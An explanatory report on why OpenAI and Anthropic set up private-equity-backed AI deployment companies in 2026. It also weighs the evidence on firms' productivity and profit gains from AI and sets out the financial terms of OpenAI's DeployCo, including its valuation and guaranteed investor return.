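# Why OpenAI and Anthropic moved into AI deployment services in 2026

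## What OpenAI and Anthropic announced in May 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each announced a new company for deployment, the industry's term for fitting an AI model to a firm's data, software, controls and working routines so that staff use it daily. OpenAI named its venture the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. Anthropic's was unnamed until July, when it became Ode with Anthropic, or Ode, as Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Much of the money for both came from private equity firms, which buy companies with pooled money, try to raise their profits and sell them some years later.

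Before these announcements, both companies had put most of their effort into building better models. A services company, by contrast, sells the time of skilled people, so it can grow only by hiring more of them.

### How the two companies sold AI to businesses before

The simplest purchase was a subscription, which gives a firm's staff access to ChatGPT or Claude as a finished product. By February 2026 the consulting and IT firm Accenture had begun issuing ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to tens of thousands of its employees, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026). Firms with programmers could also buy access to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Inter Capital, an investment site, ranks the API as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue. Customers pay for each token,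 a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, with no minimum commitment, and heavy users can sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity. Developers can also reach Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Sacra, a research site on private companies.

OpenAI (2026) said in its launch announcement for DeployCo that more than one million businesses had adopted its products and APIs. But customers with a subscription or API access still have to work out what to do with the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic sent their own engineers to some of them.

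Engineers who work for a supplier but build and adapt systems inside a customer's organisation are usually called forward deployed engineers (FDEs). *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) traces the role to Palantir, a data-analysis company that had more FDEs than ordinary software engineers until 2016. OpenAI's FDE team had more than a hundred members, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI typically placed one to five of them with a customer for anything from months to years, so a hundred engineers could serve between twenty and a hundred customers at a time. Anthropic had a similar in-house group, its applied AI team, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* noted limits to how far it could grow.

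Systems integrators, which are outside consulting or IT firms that install and connect other companies' technology, led the work for the largest customers. Anthropic had made agreements with Deloitte and Cognizant in 2025, Accenture that December and Infosys in February 2026, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. On 12 March it brought such agreements into the Claude Partner Network and committed $100 million to the programme, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network*.

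OpenAI had announced its own version, Frontier Alliances, on 23 February, with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. According to Fortune (2026), BCG and McKinsey mainly advise a customer's leaders on where and how to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Accenture and Capgemini also do integration work on data architecture and cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's FDEs were to work alongside all four firms.

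Avanade was a precedent for going further than partnership. Microsoft and Accenture formed the joint company in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large enterprises, as Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* noted in March. Accenture eventually took control of it, and Microsoft kept a minority share.

### What the work consists of

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), which announced the venture that became Ode, describes a network of physician practices as a possible customer. Its clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding (turning diagnoses and treatments into billing codes), prior authorisations (getting an insurer's approval before treatment) and compliance reviews. If the network had a few dozen sites and a small IT department, it would be the kind of mid-sized company that both ventures' backers had in mind, large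 enough to gain from a custom AI system but without the staff to build one. Anthropic's other examples were community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems.

If the network bought every doctor a subscription, the doctors could paste notes into a chat window and get tidier notes back, but the model would not be connected to the patient records, the insurers' forms or the rules on who may see what. The engineers make those connections. OpenAI described how an engagement, meaning one paid project for one customer, usually runs. It begins with a diagnostic of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a small number of workflows, and the engineers design, build and test a system for each and put it into daily use. For the physicians, the diagnostic might single out prior authorisations. The engineers might then build a tool that reads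 the record, drafts the request in the insurer's format and waits for a clinician to approve it.

In June, Anthropic warned in *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) that many large enterprises had run a successful pilot and then discovered that they still lacked a system the business could depend on. According to Anthropic, most of the effort goes into integration, evaluation and changes in how people work.

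Suppose a private equity firm owns the network as one of its portfolio companies. The firm can introduce the engineers to the network's managers and, if the tool works, to the managers of its other portfolio companies. It may also own preferred or common equity in the venture that employs the engineers. Preferred holders are paid first, which gives them some protection from loss that common holders don't have. If the venture failed and its assets sold for only half of what the preferred holders had invested, they would take all the proceeds and the common holders would get nothing. In March, OpenAI was offering investors preferred equity and Anthropic was offering common equity, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026).

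### From the first reports to the launches

Word of both ventures got out some two months before either company confirmed anything in detail.

- 11 March: The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was in talks with a group of private equity firms that included Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Reuters' *Anthropic in talks with private equity firms on AI joint venture* relayed the report, which described a consulting business on Palantir's model for companies that those firms backed.
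- 16 March: Reuters and, separately, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Bain Capital, Brookfield and others. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told Reuters that the company was building "a deployment arm" and would say more later.
- 7 April: The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to invest $200m in private equity venture* (2026) reported that Anthropic's talks were continuing and that it might put in about $200 million of its own. The report named a third firm, Permira, which does not appear among the backers that Anthropic listed in May.
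- 4 May: Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs announced their company, which would serve mid-sized businesses.
- 5 May: Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic ventures in talks to buy AI services firms, sources say* reported that both ventures wanted to buy firms that already did this work, and that OpenAI's was in advanced talks on three purchases.
- 11 May: OpenAI launched DeployCo with more than $4 billion of initial investment from a partnership that TPG led. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

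### The explanations offered at the time

Four explanations for the ventures were in circulation that May, and most of the people who offered them had money at stake.

Both AI companies said that businesses need hands-on help to turn access to a model into gains. OpenAI had written in February that its customers were limited by how they built and ran agents, not by the model's intelligence. On 4 May Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, told Axios that there was "a big gap" between what AI could do and the value that the market was getting from it. A week later David Trujillo, a partner at the investment firm TPG, said in a television interview excerpted in TPG's *Bloomberg Deals* that the models had progressed far beyond enterprises' ability to use them. Axios had written in March that a private equity firm could buy licences for its companies, but that the companies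 might not know what to do next. It added that more than a few chief executives regretted the time and money they had lost on failed AI experiments.

The companies added that the help should come from people close to the model's makers. According to the joint press release that Blackstone (2026) published, Claude's capabilities change every month or even every week, so a customer's system has to change with them. OpenAI likewise promised that DeployCo's engineers would build for abilities that its models did not yet have. These claims all serve the interests of the companies making them. If the models are good enough and the difficulty lies in the customer's organisation, OpenAI and Anthropic are not at fault and can sell deployment services as well as models. The need to keep up with the models is also a reason to hire their affiliates over an independent consultant. TPG also stood to benefit,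 because it had just invested in the company that would do the work.

Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, spoke most plainly about the shortage of engineers. He called the lack of people skilled in installing AI one of the most significant bottlenecks to its adoption, and said the new company could help by increasing their number. The joint press release described the necessary expertise as scarce even among the world's most sophisticated organisations. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that enterprise demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model", and in the same statement praised the systems integrators that already sold it.

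Reuters, citing sources, reported on 5 May that the two ventures were looking for hundreds of engineers and consultants and expected to spend most of their capital on buying the firms that employed them. Reuters also noted that selling AI to companies still took a lot of skilled labour, although people often describe AI as a high-margin software business that could make consultants unnecessary.

Blackstone has a financial interest in the scarcity because it part-owns a company that sells what is scarce. It also had a $1 billion stake in Anthropic itself, if *Anthropic and Blackstone negotiate an AI consulting joint venture* (2026), an item from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, is right. Rao was speaking for a company that would soon prepare to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that demand exceeds supply.

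Companies, investors and reporters all mentioned the customers that private equity owners could bring. OpenAI wrote that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsored more than 2,000 businesses. Anthropic's backers described a network of hundreds of companies and expected the first customers to include their own portfolio companies and independent ones. Patrick Healy, the chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, said the investors had "the reach to scale fast" and that the near-term value to his firm's portfolio companies was substantial. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs said the venture would give companies of this size access to forward deployed engineers, and called it a compelling investment for the bank's clients. In March, three unnamed sources had told Reuters that the AI companies were courting private equity firms because these firms control businesses and influence their software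 spending. Axios called the portfolios a built-in distribution channel that was much quicker to use than approaching each company separately. It also reported that Anthropic's venture would develop "templates" so that engineers could repeat at one firm what had worked at another.

The investors were part-owners of the supplier and also owned many of its first customers. They had their own worry about AI. Reuters reported that its advance had shaken the valuations of software companies, many of which private equity firms own, and described the OpenAI deal as a potential lifeline for portfolio companies that AI threatened. Trujillo gave a calmer account in Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*, attributing the deal to demand from the managers of TPG's companies, who remained free to use other AI suppliers. Goldman Sachs also kept its options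 open by investing in both ventures.

Reporters explained the moves as a race between the two companies for business customers before they listed their shares. Reuters wrote in March that both were courting private equity with growing urgency because they hoped to go public as soon as that year, and on 4 May Axios wrote that the listings could come as early as the autumn. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) described a race for enterprise customers in a market that was still mostly open. It cited an estimate by Goldman Sachs analysts that 20% of US businesses had adopted AI tools, mostly for a small number of tasks. A week later, Kachwala and Vinn's Reuters report on DeployCo's launch, *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment* (2026), described both OpenAI's efforts to sign corporate contracts and the rapid adoption of Claude among businesses.

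Neither company mentioned its rival or a stock market listing in its launch announcement. This is weak evidence about their motives, because US securities law restricts what a company may say about a share sale before it files for one. Reporters had no financial stake in the ventures, but they had a reason to emphasize rivalry, which makes a more exciting story than a staffing problem. Much of their information also came from unnamed people close to the deals, whose interests readers could not check. The listing plans were real. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, four weeks after unveiling its venture, that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a public offering, and it filed them publicly on 26 October.

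## What companies had measurably gained from AI

In May, Nicholas Lin of Anthropic told Axios that there was "a big gap" between AI's abilities and its value to the market. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's FDE team for four years. In July he said that the gap between what the models could do and how people actually used them had never been so great, according to 赵's account of a Wall Street Journal report. These claims differ slightly, since a firm can use AI heavily and gain nothing from it, but the case for both ventures depends on the gap being real and on engineers being able to close it.

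There is little doubt about the models' abilities. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. They also cite tests by the evaluator METR, in which new models complete longer and longer software tasks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, AI agents inside the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

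It is harder to establish what other companies have gained, partly because people treat four different measures as one: adoption, time saved on a task, output per hour and profit. The network of physician practices that Anthropic described in May, for example, counts as an adopter once its doctors start using Claude. If a doctor then drafts a prior authorisation in five minutes instead of fifteen, the network has saved time on a task. Output per hour rises only if the doctors use those ten minutes productively, such as by seeing more patients. Profit rises only if the extra patients bring in more than the network spends on the software and its installation.

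### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The trade site TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. These figures are consistent with the 20% that Semafor cited from Goldman Sachs analysts in May.

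Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", while the new one asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A restaurant that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

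Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, found that 69% of firms, and 78% of US firms, were using AI. It draws on answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly gathered between November 2025 and January 2026 through business surveys that central banks already ran.

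Much of the difference probably comes from the question. The executives saw a list that included robotics, image processing and the creation of visual content, and a firm that ticked any item counted as a user. Only 41% ticked text generation with large language models, the kind of system that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Firm size also matters, because the Census figure gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with thirty thousand, and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

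None of these figures measures how much anyone uses AI. The executives in the NBER survey used it themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. That supports Fournier's half of the claim, since firms leave much of AI's ability unused, but a firm may not use AI because it has no need for it.

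### How much time it saves

In experiments on single tasks, people who have AI often finish much faster. *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work* (Sumi, 2026) gives a range of 15% to 55%. Savings across a whole working week are smaller and depend heavily on who estimates them. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that users at OpenAI's business customers estimated that they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 12% of an eight-hour day. OpenAI published this result to show that its product works.

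A Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a much lower figure. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to payroll records. By Sumi's account, the workers saved 2.8% of their hours, or about an hour a week. The chatbots did not significantly change earnings or hours worked in any occupation, and employees received 3% to 7% of the gain as higher wages.

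The study's strength is its use of payroll records, which don't depend on workers' impressions of how much faster they worked. But if workers used the time they saved to produce more and the employer kept the proceeds, the records wouldn't show the gain, because neither pay nor hours would change. The estimates also describe chatbots as of 2024, well before companies had agents that could work for hours on their own.

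### Why a large saving on a task becomes a small one for the firm

An invented example shows how quickly a gain shrinks. A firm has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week, so 40,000 hours in all. A quarter of them use AI. For these 250 people, the tasks on which it helps fill 20% of their time, or 2,000 hours a week between them. AI cuts the time for those tasks by 30%, which saves 600 hours. As a share of all the hours worked in the firm:

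0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The users would be right to say that AI makes them nearly a third faster at the tasks they use it for. The firm would have freed the equivalent of fifteen full-time employees, but that time would be spread across 250 people, at less than two and a half hours a week each. Output rises by about 1.5% only if all of that time goes into equally valuable work. If half of it goes into longer breaks or checking the AI's work, the gain falls to about 0.75%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some of the data assume people use all the time they save productively.

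An engineer might make a difference by extending the tool to more people and more of their work. If half the staff in this example used AI on tasks that filled 40% of their hours, with the same 30% saving, the firm would save 6% of its hours, four times as much as before, without any improvement in the model. Making the model faster at what it already does would add less.

Economists who forecast AI's effect on whole countries use similar arithmetic, and their results depend on their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu used the same formula in 2024 as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Acemoglu forecast a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points every year.

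### What happened to output

The NBER survey offers the broadest evidence on output, as opposed to time. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29%. Because 89% of firms counted as zero, the net gain among the rest averaged about 2.6%.

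A scale like that may miss small improvements, because an executive whose firm had gained half a percent could easily choose "no impact", but it is unlikely to miss large ones. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected about 2.3%. Even over that period, 60% of the executives expected no effect. Their earlier forecasts of sales and employment at their own firms had been accurate, which gives some reason to trust these predictions, although they had no experience forecasting AI's effects.

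For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, at American firms around the end of 2025. The executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% during 2025. The researchers also calculated the productivity gain implied by the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and staffing. This implied gain was about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

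The executives believed AI had produced a gain at least twice as large as their own figures supported. Baslandze and colleagues think much of the difference is due to a delay between improvements in the work and increases in revenue. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, as people who have approved a purchase tend to. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a follow-up could test whether revenue catches up, as it should if the researchers are right. The executives expected the gains implied by their figures to roughly double in 2026.

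Gains from AI should appear first at software firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the paper compares firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but only part of that gain led to more finished software. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

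This is stronger evidence than either executive survey because it is based on what people did. It also matches what happened at Anthropic, whose staff are about as skilled with Claude as anyone. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as its use of agents spread, and that individual employees produced more when they adopted new tools. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic had reorganised its work around AI, so its results show what may be possible for a firm that does the same, but they are weak evidence of what a regional health system would gain.

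In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Brian Elliott, an executive in residence at the workplace consulting firm Charter, says that individuals report gains from AI but their companies see hardly any result. At a private dinner Charter hosted for human resources executives, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved.

Output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022, according to Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figures reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). New investment and heavier use of existing staff and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5%, nearly double their earlier contribution. That increase explains roughly 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration,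 leaving perhaps 0.4 for everything else, including AI. Some of the investment is in data centres, so AI may be raising productivity through spending on building it, before many companies have gained from using it.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note found limited signs of broad change in output and employment data. The economist Alex Imas disagrees. Until March 2026 he had written that gains on individual tasks were not yet visible in the national figures, but in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he took a large upward revision to the data as a sign that AI was beginning to raise productivity. A single revision is weak evidence for that, though he may be right.

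### What happened to profit, and the 95% figure

Evidence on profit is the weakest of all. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. He concluded, as Peck reports, that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". The figures don't quite show that, because margins also depend on wages, interest rates and competition, and a gain from AI could have offset a loss elsewhere. Firms also pay for AI before they see any return. Still, gains as large as those AI companies talk about should have been visible by now in some industries.

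In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 39% of respondents reported that AI had some effect on company-wide operating profit, according to Digital Thrive AI's *State of AI Report*. A much better-known figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" despite $30–40 billion of corporate spending on generative AI. NANDA is a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs technical standards for AI agents.

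The finding behind the headline was narrower. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes this sentence from the report: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". The sentence is about pilots, while the headline is about organisations, and a pilot can earn something without earning millions. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, searched the report for the source of the 95% and found only a figure of 5% for custom AI tools that companies had "successfully implemented". Success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that earned slightly more than it cost could have counted as a failure.

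In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quotes Werbach and also examines the chart that seems to have produced the number. For custom tools, it shows 60% of organisations investigating them, 20% running a pilot and 5% succeeding. If all three are shares of the whole sample, 25% of pilots succeeded and 75% failed, but Raynovich could not tell from the report whether they are. The chart also shows a 40% success rate for general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, a figure hardly anyone quoted. Raynovich has a commercial interest, since his firm sells access to a database of successful AI projects that he admits leaves out failures, but his objections to the chart still hold.

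The sample was also small. A summary of the report lists 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Five percent would be two or three of the interviews, or about eight of the survey respondents. The sample size is uncertain, however, because Fortune's coverage, which beSpacific's *MIT report* reproduces, gives 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees.

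The claim that 95% of AI pilots were failing spread so far partly because of the headline. Estrada reported it in Fortune on 18 August (*MIT report*, 2025), and within days other business publications had similar headlines. MIT's name gave the figure authority, and few readers could check it because the report was available only through a request form. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), traders were already nervous after remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and mistook the report for a verdict on AI in general.

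Sceptics could cite the 95% figure as evidence against AI, and anyone who sold help with AI could cite it as proof that companies needed that help. MIT NANDA blamed poor integration and tools that did not learn from use more than the quality of the models, and Lin and Fournier gave a similar explanation a year later. This explanation may be correct, but the 95% figure is not evidence for it.

### The productivity J-curve

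Some economists expected the early figures to be poor. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson coined the term "productivity J-curve" for a pattern in which measured productivity dips after firms adopt a major new technology and later climbs above its old level. The dip occurs because statisticians record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but mostly don't do the same when employees spend months redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and training each other. That work is also an investment, but the statistics mostly count the hours spent on it and not what it produces.

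In another invented example, 100 employees produce 100 units a week. The firm takes five of them off production for a year to reorganise the work around AI. Output drops to 95 units with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the other 95 employees are as productive as before. The next year the five return to production, the new methods make everyone 6% more productive, and output reaches 106 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 12% that year, about twice the real improvement of 6%.

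There is some historical support for expecting delayed gains. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to change their layouts. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity grew by 3.3% a year between 1996 and 2004. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compares the present with the start of that boom. In both periods, output per hour rose before total factor productivity, which measures output against capital as well as labour. The bank's researchers call themselves cautiously optimistic.

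The J-curve is difficult to apply to AI in 2026 because the initial dip in productivity is missing. If many firms were going through a costly reorganisation, some of their executives should have reported that AI had lowered productivity. In the NBER survey, the few who reported any effect mostly reported a gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that small companies' spending on AI went mainly on running costs such as subscriptions. Most firms have probably not begun to reorganise, and those that haven't cannot expect the delayed gains the theory predicts. The theory is also hard to refute while measured gains stay low, because a technology with little to offer would produce the same results.

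### Which of these problems engineers could fix

AI may have produced gains that the figures miss. Output per hour is an unreliable guide over short periods. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) attributes most of its wild swing during the pandemic to changes in who was working and how intensively, and little to changes in efficiency. Better service at the same price may not count as output at all. Forward deployed engineers could help a customer measure a workflow before and after they change it, which few firms seem to do, but they can't fix the national statistics. If firms have already gained more than their accounts show, the productivity gap is smaller than Lin and Fournier claimed, and companies have less need of forward deployed engineers.

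It may also be too early to see gains. The two executive surveys closed in January 2026 and the Danish estimates are two years old, so none of them covers the agents that firms could buy by the autumn. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, though such remarks are weak evidence of actual gains. If firms need time, engineers can shorten the wait by doing in months what an inexperienced IT department might take years to work out. The customer would then be paying for speed, which is worth most to an owner who plans to sell the company in a few years.

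The models may not suit much of the work, a less welcome possibility for both AI companies. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms about their reasons for not investing, 42% said the technology was too immature and 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it. The models have improved a good deal since then. An engineer can steer a customer towards tasks that a model does well and add checks on its output, as an OpenAI engineer did for a credit-risk tool at the Spanish bank BBVA. But if a model can't do the task, the customer has to wait for a better model.

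The ventures depend on the explanation that companies deployed AI poorly, which is also the explanation with the best evidence. The review queues that Chen and Stratton found come from how firms organise work, and a better model would not remove them unless people trusted it enough to check less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic interviewed its own customers and had a services affiliate to promote, but executives who spoke to Peck also thought that whole workflows might need redesigning.

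Engineers can fix only part of this. They can connect a model to a firm's records and build a system that checks its work, but they can't change the jobs in a department or overrule a manager who prefers the old ones. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that companies were stopping AI projects wherever they feared legal liability, and gave banks as an example. None of the studies compares firms that had a supplier's engineers on site with firms that did not, so the evidence that engineers close the gap comes only from individual cases.

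Many firms could not afford to find out whether they would gain from AI. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, well below one engineer's salary.

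## The OpenAI Deployment Company

DeployCo opened in May 2026 with more than $4 billion, which OpenAI said would go toward expanding and buying other firms. Its first purchase was Tomoro, and in July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

OpenAI described the new company as a standalone business unit that could develop its own way of working, but also as "an extension of OpenAI" whose engineers would stay close to the people building the models. OpenAI kept control of the company, although outside investors supplied most of the cash.

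### Owners and investors

OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo. It also holds super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*, an account of a Financial Times report. With enough of these shares, OpenAI could sell its majority and still control the company. The investors have much less say. On an earnings call in May, Brookfield (2026), which had agreed to invest $500 million, described its rights as "standard minority governance".

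OpenAI said it had 19 partners and named 15 of them. TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other founding partners are the investment firms B Capital, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Warburg Pincus and WCAS, the banks Goldman Sachs and BBVA, and the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp. Three consulting firms, McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company, also invested. Advent published a copy of OpenAI's announcement that also lists the investment firm Thrive, so at least three partners remain unnamed.

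### The $4 billion and the $10 billion

Some reports gave the impression that DeployCo had raised $10 billion. Bloomberg wrote in March of a "$10 billion joint venture", and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) called it "a $10bn vehicle" in May. In fact the $10 billion was a pre-money valuation, the value that OpenAI and the investors agreed to put on the company before any new cash went in, according to Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants*. The new cash was about $4 billion. Together they made the company worth $14 billion on paper, so the share that $4 billion bought was:

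4 ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.286, or 28.6%.

If the company had been worth $10 billion with the new cash included, the same $4 billion would have bought 40%.

DeployCo had hardly any staff or customers of its own when investors agreed to the $10 billion valuation. The valuation must therefore have been based mostly on what OpenAI would contribute, which was its name, its client list, early knowledge of its models and some engineers on loan. This was a high valuation for a company with no track record, and OpenAI had to offer investors generous terms in return.

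OpenAI was also to invest about $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion later. It is unclear whether the $500 million is part of the $4 billion. The Next Web, following the Financial Times, listed it separately from the roughly $4 billion that the private equity firms were committing. But on an August earnings call, TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, included OpenAI among those who had together committed "more than $4 billion" (TPG, *Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026).

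Both accounts could be right. If the outside investors put in $4 billion and OpenAI put in $500 million, the total is $4.5 billion, which is consistent with "more than $4 billion", and the outsiders own 27.6%. If the total was about $4 billion including OpenAI's money, the outsiders put in $3.5 billion and own 25%. OpenAI has a comfortable majority either way. The difference matters more for the size of OpenAI's guarantee, because only the outside investors need one.

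### The investors' terms

The outside investors hold preferred equity. Axios reported that they can leave after five years with a guaranteed 17.5% gain from OpenAI, and that a cap limits how much more they can make. Axios did not know the level of the cap.

A "17.5% gain" could mean 17.5% in total or 17.5% every year, and the two are far apart after five years:

- As a total: $4 billion × 1.175 = $4.7 billion.
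- As a yearly return that compounds: $4 billion × 1.175⁵ = about $8.96 billion.

OpenAI would be guaranteeing a profit of $0.7 billion in the first case and nearly $5 billion in the second.

The evidence strongly suggests that the return is yearly. Both of The Next Web's articles call it annual, one citing the Financial Times and the other Reuters. Anuj Ranjan, the chief executive of Brookfield's listed private equity arm, which is one of the investors, told analysts in May that the investment had "a minimum return in the high teens", above the 15% that Brookfield aims for. Private equity firms normally state such targets as yearly rates. A total of 17.5% over five years would be only about 3.3% a year, far below Brookfield's target.

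Ranjan's finance chief, Jaspreet Dehl, confirmed the guarantee in July, calling it "a guaranteed return within our targeted range of returns" in Brookfield Business Corporation's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026). Dehl had given that range in May as 15% to 20%. Neither executive gave the exact figure of 17.5%. According to Private Equity Wire, TPG declined to comment on reports of a guarantee. It is also unclear whether the return compounds. If it does not, the investors are due $700 million for each of the five years, and their $4 billion becomes $7.5 billion.

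The guarantee costs OpenAI more if DeployCo does badly. These figures assume that the return compounds, that the outside investors own 28.6% and that OpenAI owns the rest. If DeployCo is worth $6 billion after five years, the investors take all of it and OpenAI owes them another $2.96 billion. If it is worth $20 billion, the investors' shares would be worth $5.7 billion, but they still take the guaranteed $8.96 billion and OpenAI bears the difference. The guarantee costs OpenAI nothing only if DeployCo is worth more than about $31 billion, which is over twice its initial value on paper. Above that level, the investors' gains grow with the company until they reach the cap. The full contract is not public, and its details could change these figures.

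The investment looks much like a loan at 17.5% interest with some chance of a higher return, because it has a minimum return, an exit date and a guarantor. The Next Web expected this resemblance to draw attention from accounting and securities regulators.

### Why OpenAI would accept such terms

The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February and could have funded DeployCo alone with less than 4% of that. It concluded that OpenAI took on private equity investors to gain distribution, because firms with money in DeployCo would have a reason to bring it their portfolio companies.

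Outlook Business' *OpenAI Lures Private Equity with Guaranteed Return to Outpace Anthropic*, which draws on a Reuters report from March, also gives financial reasons. Engineers who adapt a model for a customer cost a lot before they bring in revenue, and outside investors could share that cost. A separate company would also let OpenAI show its services business apart from the rest before a stock market listing. OpenAI offered better terms than preferred investors usually get, which would help it compete with Anthropic for the same firms' money.

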